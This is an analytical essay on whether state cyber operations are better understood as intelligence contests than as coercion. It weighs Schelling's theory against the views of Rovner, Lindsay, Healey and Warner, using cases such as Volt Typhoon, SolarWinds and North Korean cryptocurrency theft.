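# Cyber operations as intelligence contests rather than instruments of coercion

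## Espionage, coercion and the question between them

A cyber operation is an action that a state or its agents take in another party's computer systems to copy, alter, disrupt or destroy something there. States have run such operations for decades, but scholars of international security still disagree about how to classify them. The older comparison was with war, in which computers would serve as weapons to damage an enemy or frighten it into giving way. Many scholars now think the operations are closer to spying. They see most of what states do to each other's networks as part of an intelligence contest, a continuing rivalry to collect, protect and corrupt secret information for relative advantage. They think only a small part is meant to force a rival to change its policy.

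Spying on a rival depends on secrecy, which would defeat the purpose of a threat because the rival has to know about it. If cyber operations are mostly spying, plans that rely on them to frighten other states may be mistaken.

### Getting into a system, and what happens next

*Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of a 2009 study by the US National Academies, says that an intruder needs a vulnerability, access to it and a payload. It compares the target to a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that someone can pick, and access is a way of reaching the cabinet, which is much harder if the cabinet is on the International Space Station than if it is in a Washington office. The payload is what the intruder does once the drawer is open, such as destroying or altering the papers. The comparison can be extended to spying, where the intruder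 copies the papers and leaves.

Gaining access to a well-guarded system can take a great deal of work. An intruder can reach a public website over the open Internet with little preparation, but reaching the electronics aboard a fighter aircraft would require somebody close to the machine or access to its supply chain. Some connections are also temporary. A submarine's office network, for example, may connect to the Internet in port and lose the connection at sea. Intruders who get in therefore often want to keep their access, which specialists call persistence. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon kept their access to some American systems for at least five years, according to Nextgov's *Chinese hackers embedded in U.S. networks for years, pre-positioning for future attacks* (2024).

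The effect comes last in a cyber operation and is hard to predict. The important effects are usually indirect, such as those on the pump that a computer controls or the decision somebody makes from its data. Small details of a machine's configuration can change the result, and attackers often cannot forecast how the damage will spread.

Cyber espionage and cyberattacks differ only in their payload, so a defender who finds an intruder may be unable to tell which is under way. The National Academies warned that this could lead to bad decisions. American agencies had to infer the purpose of Volt Typhoon, a group that had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of them in Guam. In a joint advisory carried by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), the agencies judged with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, or gaining access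 in peacetime so that it could exploit or damage the systems later. They wrote that its choice of targets and pattern of behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. In TSA's *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), officials described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from espionage to pre-positioning. A year later, the US intelligence community expected China to continue cyber operations "for both espionage and strategic advantage", as MeriTalk reported. These descriptions are compatible because the same access can serve both purposes.

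In practice, an espionage payload has to run undetected, while secrecy often matters far less in an operation meant to cause damage.

### The words for secret work

Espionage is the secret collection of information that its holder wants to protect. The political scientist Joshua Rovner gives Chinese theft of intellectual property as an example in Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable* (2020). He writes that China has tried to use stolen information to reduce its military disadvantages, with mixed results.

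Specialists distinguish between "clandestine" and "covert" operations, although ordinary English treats the words as synonyms. A clandestine operation hides its own existence, as when an intelligence officer recruits a source inside a foreign government. A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad that hides its sponsor but has visible results. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022) cites the coup that the CIA organised in Iran in 1953, which visibly brought down a government. Covert action therefore depends on defeating attribution, the identification of who carried out an operation. This may succeed only temporarily. William Colby, a former CIA director, thought officials should assume that the American role would come out at some point.

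Counterintelligence means finding, blocking and misleading a rival's intelligence work. The legal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), covers protection against sabotage and assassination as well as espionage. The FBI was conducting counterintelligence when it removed Volt Typhoon from the hijacked routers the group had been using, an operation Nextgov reported in early 2024.

Sabotage means deliberately damaging or degrading a rival's equipment, data or organisation, usually in secret. Rovner counts it as part of an intelligence contest and lists the alleged attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz among the few publicly known cases of direct sabotage through computers. Sabotage is the hardest of these activities to classify, because coercers also threaten damage.

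### The power to hurt

Coercion means changing what a rival chooses to do by threatening harm or by inflicting it in measured amounts. The classic account is *Arms and Influence* (1966), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. In its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling argues that inflicting pain gains nothing directly and is useful only because people will act to avoid it. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," he wrote. For the bargain to work, the victim must expect the harm and be able to escape it by giving way. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed. If each delighted only in the other's suffering, they would hurt each other and have nothing to negotiate.

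Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force, which takes or destroys something directly and does not need the rival to comply. Brute force succeeds when a state uses it, while the power to hurt succeeds best when held in reserve. The same act can be either, depending on its aim. At Verdun, in the First World War, the Germans set out to wear down hundreds of thousands of French soldiers, and an observer could not have told from the shelling whether this was brute force or coercion. Schelling argued that it was brute force if the aim was to remove the French infantry as a military obstacle, and coercion if the aim was to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would give up.

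Coercion can take the form of deterrence, which persuades a rival not to act, or compellence, which persuades it to act or to stop what it is already doing. Schelling explains the difference with cars in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter. A driver who parks across a road is practising deterrence, because he can wait indefinitely and leave others to decide whether to hit him. A driver who wants the parked car out of his way has a harder task, because he must drive at it so fast that he cannot stop in time and only the other driver can prevent a crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, or "tomorrow never comes", and a stopping point, because a rival told to go back needs to know how far. Professionals confuse these terms too. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, a new American doctrine publication used "compellence" to mean what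 Schelling had called brute force.

Strategists also distinguish between threatening to punish a rival for an act, so that the harm outweighs the gain, and threatening to make the act fail, which they call denial. A state that fears invasion can threaten to bomb the invader's cities, or lay enough mines to convince the invader that the crossing is hopeless. Denial is close to brute force because mines stop tanks whether or not the invader is deterred. Sabotage of a weapons programme is ambiguous in the same way, since it can hinder the programme whether or not it persuades the rival to give it up.

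A state can also get around a rival's threats. Schelling's example is a child whose parents have told him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and no single step seems worth a quarrel. A state does not need to make a threat to achieve a fait accompli, a limited gain that it takes without the target's consent and keeps because the target does not notice or does not respond.

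### What a threat has to contain

Schelling did not number the requirements of a coercive threat, but his two chapters yield four.

1. The target has to believe in the capability. When American troops reached Mexico City in 1847 they did not need to spell out what they could do to it, Schelling observed, because the Mexican government already knew what had happened at Vera Cruz, which they had shelled.
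2. The demand has to be clear. The victim must understand which conduct will bring the harm and which will stop it, and he may also need to hear what the other side does *not* want from him.
3. The sender has to be willing to act, and to look it. Schelling thought intentions the hardest thing to communicate. He borrowed a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a maker of explosives who walks safely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. Governments cannot easily acquire that sort of reputation. What they can do is burn their bridges, putting themselves where they would have no choice except to react as they had promised.
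4. Compliance has to bring safety. "One more step and I shoot" is a deterrent only if the man who stops will not get shot anyway. A rival who expects an attack whatever he does has more reason to go ahead, and to hurry.

A threat is credible when the target believes that the sender can carry it out and will do so if the condition is met. States try to create that belief with signals, acts or statements that show a rival their capability or intentions. Schelling accepted some vagueness, since a state might keep an enemy guessing to make him anxious or leave his defences less prepared. But a state that wants a particular result has to make clear what would satisfy it.

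Coercion requires disclosure, which intelligence services spend much of their effort avoiding. According to Rovner, states in an open arms race or at war want their adversaries to see that the balance of power is against them, which requires transparency. A state in an intelligence contest instead benefits from keeping its adversary uninformed.

### From "cyber war" to doubts about it

In *Cyberwar and Netwar*, excerpted from a 1993 article, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1995) used "cyberwar" to mean conducting military operations on information-related principles, such as learning everything about the enemy while letting him learn little. This early academic use of the term had little to do with hacking. Their model was the thirteenth-century Mongol army, whose mounted messengers kept distant commanders in daily touch. They thought cyberwar might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg had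 been to the twentieth, and suggested that deterrence might come to depend as much on a country's cyber posture as on its armed forces.

Over the next two decades the word narrowed to mean attacks through computer networks, and strategists tried to apply Cold War ideas about deterrence to them. The ideas fit poorly, for reasons the National Academies had set out by 2009. An attacker can conceal its identity fairly easily, and threats of retaliation deter much less when the attacker expects to stay anonymous. The results of an attack are also uncertain, and some tools work only once or a few times.

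Thomas Rid, another political scientist, then argued against the idea of cyber war in an article and a book, both called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. He argued that war is violent, instrumental and political, and that no cyber attack had been all three. He sorted hostile acts in computer networks into sabotage, espionage and subversion. The security technologist Schneier (2013), in *Book Review*, found the case convincing and added that frightening talk of cyber war was serving to justify major changes in how the Internet works. Stone was less persuaded, arguing in *Cyber War Will Take Place* that the supposed bloodlessness of cyber attacks did not settle the matter because scholars had yet to work out properly how force, violence and lethality relate to one another.

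In 2020 Chesney and colleagues opened their debate with "Cyber war is out. But what is in?" Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then tested the older expectations of cyber war. *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence institute RUSI, lists at least nine new families of data-wiping software and 100 targeted organisations in Ukraine, but records no cyber attack that took down the country's critical infrastructure. The operations added to the friction of the war without deciding it. This is fair evidence against cyber operations as decisive weapons, but it bears less on threats, which can succeed without being carried out. The comparison with spying also remains disputed. Peters, reviewing *Deter, Disrupt, or Deceive* (2023), edited by Chesney and Smeets, found no agreement among its contributors on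 whether cyber operations are merely an intelligence resource or a strategic tool of policy.

### Secret acts and open threats

American law mixes espionage and coercion. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, Congress affirmed that the armed forces may conduct clandestine operations in cyberspace, meaning operations that are not intended to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The Congressional Research Service lists deterring hostilities among their purposes. It is not obvious how an operation meant to go unnoticed could deter anyone. Perhaps the target notices it and the public does not, in which case the deterrent effect depends heavily on how the target interprets it.

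One question is whether cyber operations are mainly an intelligence contest or can also serve as instruments of coercion. A narrower question concerns a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would refrain from seeking dominance through AI because they expected rivals to sabotage any project that tried. MAIM's success depends on whether threats to sabotage a rival's AI training, the computing work that produces a new model, can be clear and credible enough to deter. The threats might instead lead to another secret contest in which neither side knows what the other can do or what would make it stop.

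## What an intelligence contest is, and which operations fit

Most of the later debate addresses Joshua Rovner's definition of an intelligence contest. He wrote it just after a year as a visiting scholar at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, and at US Cyber Command, its military sister organisation. Cyber Command described its work in battle terms such as manoeuvre, munitions and damage assessment. Rovner (2019), in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, found this peculiar because most of what happens in cyberspace has little to do with the use of force.

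### An information duel

Rovner listed five things that rivals do in an intelligence contest:

1. They race to collect more and better information. He puts most cyber operations between great powers here, along with the work of protecting information.
2. They race to exploit what they have collected, for example by copying a weapon from stolen designs.
3. They covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances.
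4. They disable each other's capabilities through sabotage.
5. They pre-position assets that could collect intelligence if a conflict came. Before computers, this meant recruiting a source in peacetime who would report on troops in wartime.

A year later, in the roundtable that Chesney and colleagues published, Rovner shortened this to "an information duel." He explained that corrupting a rival's information leaves its officials unable to trust their data. They understand events less clearly, and in time they grow frustrated and blame one another, so sabotage may work without breaking anything.

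Besides showing strength, states at war eventually have to end the fighting, and Rovner thinks a lasting victory requires both sides to agree about the balance of power afterward. Diplomats also need openness, because they are trying to persuade other states that cooperation is worthwhile, and even allies want to check that their partners are trustworthy. An intelligence contest rewards hiding information from the rival, and it doesn't have to end or produce an agreement. A government can keep competing before its leaders have decided what they want, because better information keeps their options open.

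Rovner admits that the categories overlap, since generals also deceive their enemies and diplomats also keep secrets. The closest category to an intelligence contest is what he calls adversarial diplomacy, in which a state might drop hints about a secret weapon to make a rival doubt its defences. He distinguishes the two by purpose, because an intelligence service wants an information advantage while a diplomat wants the rival to behave differently. As with the shelling at Verdun, an observer may not be able to tell from the act alone which of these a government wants.

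### Getting the target to help

Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar, focuses on the method of intelligence rather than its goal. In his essay for Chesney and colleagues, he defined intelligence as "secret statecraft" and treated deception as a distinct strategy alongside defence and deterrence. A defender resists openly and a deterrer warns openly, whereas a deceiver gets the target to act willingly, but unwittingly, against its own interests. Colleagues confide in a mole because they think he is one of them, and a computer runs malicious software because it looks like ordinary software. Deception therefore depends on some cooperation between the two sides, because a spy can only abuse trust that already exists.

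An intelligence contest works very differently from deterrence. Lindsay observes that US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, succeeds best when it advertises them and never uses them, while the NSA succeeds best when it uses its capabilities in secret.

Sabotage fits Lindsay's definition better than Rovner's. Breaking a machine doesn't produce information, but the saboteur may well have used deception to gain access to it.

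Lindsay (2025), in *Age of Deception*, built the idea into a theory of why some intelligence operations succeed and others fail. In his theory, success depends on a vulnerable institution and a clandestine organisation skilled enough to exploit it without giving itself away. His cases run from the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in the Second World War to the pagers that Israel turned into weapons in 2024. He also argues that attackers don't simply have the upper hand in cyberspace, because the complexity that helps them deceive others can also lead them to deceive themselves, and it gives defenders room to set traps.

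Jason Healey, who has worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon and twice in the White House, thinks the book explains spying well but claims too much beyond it. Healey (2026), in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, praised its account of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and accepted its conclusions about difficult operations against well-defended targets, but did not accept that deception explains cybersecurity as a whole. Of the book's four main cases, one predates the Internet, and two stray into disinformation and Chinese domestic censorship. The computer worms that caused enormous disruption between 1998 and 2005 needed little deception, because they spread through flaws that nearly all computers shared. However, no state made those worms, so they are weaker evidence against a theory about states.

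The two also disagree about artificial intelligence. Lindsay expects the old patterns of deception to stay the same, since technology did not create them. Healey replies that AI is first speeding up the discovery of software flaws, and he quotes a warning from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that this helps attackers more than the defenders who must patch the flaws. He accepts that AI may eventually help defenders as much.

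### SolarWinds, a troll farm and a flooded website

SolarWinds, an American company, sold Orion, a program that many organisations, including much of the US government, used to manage their networks. Russian intruders hid code in an Orion update, which gave them a way into the systems of customers who installed it. About 18,000 customers were exposed. The intruders went further into the systems of a much smaller number, including fewer than ten US government agencies that investigators had identified by early January 2021, according to the official statement quoted in Internet Security Alliance's *U.S. officials characterize SolarWinds hack as 'intelligence gathering' operation*. Four American agencies called the intruder "likely Russian in origin" in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). A year later, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by Congress's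 auditors, named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The operation fits both definitions. The intruders wanted information, and they got it by having the victims install the code themselves. They made no demand, and they would have lost their access if they had announced their presence. OCCRP's *US Authorities Blame Russians for SolarWind Hack* (2021) reported that the American agencies believed the operation was "an intelligence gathering effort", but qualified this with "at this time". Their caution was sensible, because the case for espionage rests largely on the absence of any sign that the intruders had altered or destroyed data, and nobody can say what they would have done had they kept their access.

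Russian interference in the 2016 American election belongs to Rovner's third element. The historian Michael Warner, writing for Chesney and colleagues, drew on the findings of the special counsel Robert Mueller. A St Petersburg company called the Internet Research Agency began targeting the American political system as early as 2014. In February 2016 it instructed its writers to criticise Hillary Clinton and most other candidates, but to spare Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. Its Facebook groups and Instagram accounts attracted hundreds of thousands of Americans, and several political figures shared its Twitter posts. This was covert action, because the posts were public but the company hid who was writing them. It also closely matches Lindsay's idea of deception, since Americans spread the material without knowing where it came from. It is less clearly a cyber operation, because opening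 a Facebook account under a false name does not involve breaking into anything. The audience figures also measure only how many people the campaign reached, not how many minds it changed.

Denial-of-service attacks are harder to classify. The attacker floods a website with requests until it stops working, so the victim knows about the attack. Rovner (2020), in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, classes these attacks as cheap sabotage that wastes the target's time and wears down its staff. Lindsay still finds tactical deception in them, because each request looks legitimate to the server. Healey counts them among the attacks that "barely rely on deception", and points out that they were serious enough in 2000 to prompt the first White House summit on cybersecurity.

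Healey has the stronger argument. Disguising the requests may help them get through, but their volume causes the damage, and the target knows it is under attack. Healey prefers the scholar Daniel Moore's distinction between attacks that depend on a hidden presence inside the target's system and attacks that resemble a single military strike. Secrecy about the sender can still matter. A government that floods a website anonymously is conducting covert action, while one that claims responsibility and states its terms is attempting coercion. An attack that fits neither description is harassment, and the idea of an intelligence contest does little to explain it.

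### Answering a spy and answering a saboteur

In *Covert Action, Espionage, and the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, the political scientist Michael Poznansky (2021) accepts the idea of an intelligence contest but thinks it lumps together activities that call for different responses. He classes Rovner's first two elements as espionage and the next two, undermining and sabotage, as covert action. He treats pre-positioning as somewhat separate.

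Spies and covert operators both rely on secrecy, but for different reasons. Spies hide because discovery would end their access. The sponsor of a covert action usually has a political reason, such as avoiding escalation, getting around international law or keeping its own public from finding out. According to Poznansky, the victim can use that reason. If the sponsor wants to avoid escalation, the two governments may be able to bargain tacitly. If it is hiding a breach of the law or deceiving its own citizens, the victim may gain by exposing the operation.

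Espionage leaves the victim fewer options, because it is awkward to punish others for what one's own services do every day. American officials acknowledged this after intruders, allegedly based in China, stole the personnel records of at least four million federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management in 2014. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Lester Godefrey, a British government analyst, recounts the episode in *Shape or Deter?* (2022) and agrees that collection and influence operations should not be ranked on a single scale of severity, since they have different purposes. He recommends reserving deterrence for what is intolerable. Against ordinary cyber espionage, he would expose and disrupt the operations and mislead the people running them.

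On this reasoning, the right response to SolarWinds was to make networks more resilient, while election interference might deserve some kind of signal. Governments do not always keep to this distinction. Poznansky notes that the Biden administration was reportedly considering private action to send Russia a message about SolarWinds. Many members of Congress wanted reprisals for the theft of personnel records that Clapper had half admired, and Godefrey observes that these demands muddled the message to China.

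The advice is also hardest to follow in the first days after officials discover an intrusion, when they are under the most pressure to respond and may not yet be able to tell whether the intruders meant to spy or to sabotage.

### What would count against the thesis

A definition of an intelligence contest that includes theft, propaganda, sabotage and preparation for war covers almost everything a state could do to a rival's computers. If every new hack fits the definition, calling hacking an intelligence contest only renames it.

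The wording of the fourth element shows the problem. In 2019 Rovner wrote of sabotage that disables an adversary's "capabilities", but in the roundtable edited by Chesney and colleagues he used the much narrower "intelligence capabilities". Both essays give as examples the alleged attacks on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and on thousands of workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and neither target was an intelligence service. The narrow wording can be tested against evidence, and his own examples contradict it. The broad wording covers those examples, along with almost any act of destruction short of open war. Pre-positioning raises a similar problem. Rovner's fifth element concerns access for *collecting* intelligence in a conflict, whereas American agencies believed that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was preparing to cause damage.

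The thesis is easier to test as a claim about proportions, that most cyber operations between states serve to gain or deny information or to produce effects whose author stays hidden, and that few serve to extract concessions. Several observations would then count against it:

- States regularly claim their cyber operations, to the public or privately to the victim, and attach a demand.
- Targets change their policies after such demands, and nothing else explains the change as well.
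- Attackers choose targets for the pain they can inflict, and give up valuable access in order to display what they can do.
- Attackers stop when the victim complies and resume when it does not.

Criminals already use computers to coerce people. A ransomware gang locks a victim's files, demands a payment and offers to restore the files in return. Healey reports that such gangs extorted $602 million from about 1,800 victims in 2021. Since this kind of coercion is possible, the thesis that states seldom operate this way is a prediction that evidence could contradict.

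The public evidence on this prediction is biased. Stephen Hoover, a US Air Force officer who reviewed Lindsay's book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, complained that it relies mainly on open sources and gives little attention to what remains classified. This gap could make the prediction look weaker or stronger than it is, because successful espionage stays out of the public record, and so might private threats that worked. A government that gave in to such a threat would have good reason to keep quiet.

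Even if the record of cyber operations showed no coercion, Rovner would not necessarily be right, because a critic can reject both coercion and the intelligence contest as explanations. Warner objects that the scale of cyber operations makes them something more than intelligence, and Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that states use them to accumulate unilateral gains.

### Success without victory

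Rovner defines success in an intelligence contest modestly, as gaining an information advantage without creating new dangers. Nobody wins such a contest the way an army wins a battle. He argues that even someone with access to everything two rival services had collected could not name a winner. That person could work out which service held more, and perhaps which had broken into the harder targets, but a service may fail to understand what it has stolen, engineers may fail to build anything from it, and leaders may ignore good intelligence.

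Some parts of the contest are easier to measure. Poznansky notes that scholars have calculated success rates for covert attempts to change foreign governments and to influence elections, and thinks they might do the same for covert cyber operations. Defenders also measure how quickly they find intruders. Healey reports that discovering a breach took 416 days on average in 2011, but that by 2025 defenders found 61.6 per cent of incidents within 30 days. However, these figures cover all kinds of intruder, and intrusions by the best state services presumably take among the longest to find.

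Spying can provoke a crisis, which is the danger in Rovner's definition of success. Cold War intelligence services limited that danger through what he calls "rules of the game", tacit understandings about which targets and methods were acceptable. Soviet and American officers expected aggressive counterintelligence against themselves, but not against their families. Neither government could deter the other from spying, but they could make it less dangerous. A service that broke the rules risked diplomatic trouble that would outweigh whatever it might learn. Warner, in his essay for Chesney and colleagues, adds that each side tolerated the other's spies because removing them all would have required exhausting vigilance, and because it did not want to give up its own.

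Governments still enforce some of these understandings through routine practices. They expel spies who work under diplomatic cover, expect a proportionate expulsion in return, and sometimes exchange prisoners, as Russia, the United States and Britain reportedly did in 2010. But unwritten rules are hard to interpret. In 2018, Russian military intelligence officers tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former spy, with a chemical weapon in England. Godefrey has no doubt that this violated Russia's treaty obligations, but finds it much less clear whether it also broke an implicit convention against killing people whom a state has handed over in a spy swap.

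Rovner proposed some rough signs that similar rules were taking hold in cyberspace. Attackers would increasingly avoid certain kinds of target, a smaller share of state attacks would hit private firms, highly damaging attacks would become rare, and states would give up malware they could not control. He considered deterrence mostly irrelevant in cyberspace, but made an exception for major attacks on critical infrastructure. Such an attack would harm civilians and invite a ferocious response, so a threat to retaliate is believable. That response need not come through computers, so the exception does not show how a state could use cyberattacks to deter others.

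Volt Typhoon only partly meets these standards. Its targets included energy and water networks, which would be among the first things a set of rules put off limits, but it had not damaged them. Rovner suggested in 2019 that great powers might have only prepared to sabotage each other because carrying it out was risky.

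## The objection that scale makes cyber competition more than intelligence

Michael Warner accepts that states use computer networks for everything on Rovner's list, but he argues that they do so on a scale no intelligence service could have managed in the past, so the label "intelligence" no longer fits. He made this argument in the roundtable edited by Chesney and colleagues, when he was the official historian of US Cyber Command. He had earlier been a historian at the CIA.

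### Warner on secrecy and size

Warner starts from the premise that intelligence always serves some other function of the state, such as war, diplomacy or internal security. He considers a service that works only for itself dysfunctional. Rovner, by contrast, thinks an intelligence contest can continue while leaders are still unsure what they want from it.

Secrecy makes intelligence work possible but also limits its scale. Governments act less efficiently when they have to hide what they are doing, and every extra person who knows about an operation makes exposure more likely. Warner concludes that intelligence operations are useful "only in modest amounts".

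Warner thinks networks have removed that limit, at least for covert action. During the Cold War, a radio station could broadcast propaganda to a whole country, but its audience could only listen and perhaps repeat it. Someone who shares a foreign government's post on social media passes on an exact copy, often to people who trust them, without knowing where it came from. He also points to Chinese theft of intellectual property, which was widely known as a whole even though the individual thefts were stealthy.

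Chesney and his co-editor Max Smeets suspected that a state that does more in cyberspace can hide less of it. This would be a problem for the intelligence thesis, because everyone in the debate treats secrecy as central to intelligence. The editors thought the contributors had not properly addressed it.

Warner thinks the result resembles a cold war between liberal and anti-liberal governments. Networks have exposed a country's intellectual capital, its citizens' privacy and its government's legitimacy, and anti-liberal rulers believe the West is already attacking them there. Warner cites Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, who warned in 2013, after the Arab Spring uprisings, that a thriving state could collapse into war within months or even days. He also cites Hillary Clinton, who wrote in her memoirs that by 2011 the United States had spent more than $45 million on tools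 to protect dissidents online and trained over five thousand activists. China built its "Great Firewall" to keep foreign websites out. Warner argues that because governments do much of this openly, it cannot be intelligence.

However, censoring one's own citizens and training activists take place outside a rival's computers, so they are little evidence of what states do inside them. Warner's better example is Cyber Command, which captured malware in foreign networks and posted it on VirusTotal, a public malware database. But Rovner could fairly call that counterintelligence, since exposing a rival's tools spoils its operations.

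### Lindsay's reply

Jon Lindsay agrees that the scale is unprecedented but does not think it changes the politics. A government that deceives a million people still gets each of them to act unwittingly against their own interests. However, many more people can now practise deception or need to guard against it. Corporate IT departments have reinvented counterintelligence under names such as "threat hunting". The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which exposes government spying on civil society, now restricts access to its rooms and divides up its data much as a spy agency would.

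Lindsay also argues that deception is hard to scale. It becomes harder as the target becomes more valuable, and a campaign against many well-defended targets needs a separate, laborious deception for each one. Staying anonymous also gets harder, because few states could have done the work and the victim will pay for a thorough investigation. Large campaigns should therefore concentrate on easy targets, where failure has minor consequences.

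Lindsay suspects that Cyber Command has reasons of its own for describing the work as military. The command grew out of the NSA, and in 2020 it still shared a commander with the agency and depended on its expertise. American law separates military operations from covert action, which lies outside the armed forces' ordinary powers. Lindsay compares the command with the US Air Force. While American airmen still belonged to the Army, they developed a doctrine of strategic bombing that promised victory without the other services. The doctrine helped the young Air Force as an institution, although it often disappointed in war. Lindsay thinks Cyber Command's claim to produce strategic effects without war helps the command in a similar way.

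This does not refute Warner, since an organisation can benefit from a true claim, but it weakens one piece of his evidence. He cites an American law for fiscal year 2020 that classed clandestine military operations in the information environment as traditional military activity. Congress was deciding who would supervise the operations, not what they are. Lindsay writes, "Cyber security is intelligence, even if CYBERCOM is not," but he concedes that armed forces may be better than intelligence agencies at running operations in bulk, because they have more experience of standardising people, procedures and supplies.

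### From constant contact to the fait accompli

Michael Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, of the University of Cincinnati, offer a more complete alternative, which they call cyber persistence theory. They begin with how networks are built and argue as follows:

1. Global networks are interconnected, so every state that uses them is in constant contact with every other state, friend or enemy.
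2. The networks are full of weaknesses but resilient as a whole. States can exploit the weaknesses on a large scale without much fear of wrecking a system they all use.
3. The networks hold or lead to much of what makes a state rich and powerful, so each state should assume that rivals may be exploiting its sources of power at any moment.
4. A state that waits to be attacked will fall behind. It has to keep acting, both to close its own weaknesses and to exploit those of its rivals.
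5. Acting persistently also pays, because small gains add up without any one of them justifying an armed response. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the resulting tacit limits "agreed competition".

The fourth step is the weakest. Constant contact gives states an opportunity to attack and a reason to worry, but it does not determine how much they should attack rather than defend. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that a state could escape constant contact by disconnecting from the network. Their theory also does little to explain why states on the same network behave so differently. Lindsay's side looks instead at how well each state's organisations carry out deception and fit it into a wider strategy.

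Fischerkeller and Harknett call the gains in the final step cyber faits accomplis, which a state keeps because the target does not or cannot respond. When a country seizes a strip of land, its neighbour usually has to decide whether to fight, but the victim of a cyber operation may never learn that it happened.

A state seeking faits accomplis chooses different targets from a coercer. It looks for whatever it can use now, while a coercer looks for something the rival could not bear to lose and holds back from destroying it. One operation may gain very little, but Fischerkeller and Harknett think a long campaign can shift power between states.

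Ordinary espionage fits this definition, since a spy who copies a document keeps the copy and hopes the owner never notices. The two theories therefore cover many of the same operations, and choosing between them requires evidence of the operations' cumulative effects.

### What North Korea has stolen

Fischerkeller and Harknett's best example is North Korea, which the UN Security Council has sanctioned over its weapons programmes since 2006. Sanctions are a form of compellence because they are meant to hurt a country until its government changes course. North Korea has used theft to reduce the harm.

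North Korea's hackers first targeted banks, studying them for months before sending false payment instructions through SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international transfers. They tried to steal nearly $1 billion this way, according to 38 North's *From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower* (2026), and by 2017 theft was central to the country's foreign revenue. They then turned to cryptocurrency exchanges, which held a lot of money and often guarded it badly. In August 2019 a UN panel of experts estimated that North Korea had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes through cyber operations.

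A Russian veto ended the panel, as Japan's UN ambassador recalled in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki* (Yamazaki, 2026). Eleven countries set up their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, whose report *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) put the thefts at no less than $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The 2024 figure includes only thefts that the governments could attribute to North Korea with high certainty. The US State Department later raised the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

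In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea within days (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, reports in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* that most of the money left in about 20 minutes. The firm counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, totaling $12.8 billion, of which $7.4 billion was stolen in 2026.

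North Korea cannot spend all of this money. Issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency) helped freeze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft. By late November, American prosecutors were seeking forfeiture of over $1.1 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). In *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), the researcher Michael Barnhart says the hackers usually hand stolen coins straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then carry the risk, but they presumably pay well below face value.

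The effect on North Korea's weapons is harder to measure. The White House estimated in 2023 that cyber theft paid for half of the missile programme (The Washington Times, 2023). The monitoring team found more direct evidence of sanctions evasion. North Korean officials had used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper, which is used in munitions. Nobody can say how far the weapons programmes would have got without the stolen money, and they were under way long before theft became central to the country's revenue. Still, billions of dollars matter a great deal to a government that sanctions have shut out of much ordinary trade.

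The thefts fit Rovner's definition badly, because the hackers want money and have little use for an information advantage. Lindsay can accommodate them more easily, since he counts North Korean fraud as secret statecraft because the thieves rely on deception to get in. But the secrecy did not last, as Binance knew about its loss almost at once. The thieves kept much of the money because nobody could take it back, which made the theft a fait accompli.

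The figures give less support to the idea that many small gains add up. TRM Labs attributes $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion to five thefts, and Binance accounts for about half of the total. The figures also do not fully fit Lindsay's view of valuable targets, since the largest exchange suffered the largest loss. He could answer that an exchange is much easier to deceive than a nuclear command system, and that the public does not hear about most failed attempts.

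The ideological struggle Warner describes explains even less about North Korea's thefts. The monitoring team found that the country stole from companies all over the world, which is consistent with a financial motive.

### Stolen designs

Chinese theft of intellectual property involves larger sums, but the evidence is weaker. Fischerkeller (2020), in *The Fait Accompli and Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, cites estimates that it costs the American economy between $250 billion and $600 billion a year. He argues that the theft has cushioned China's slowing growth and helped the Communist Party keep its legitimacy.

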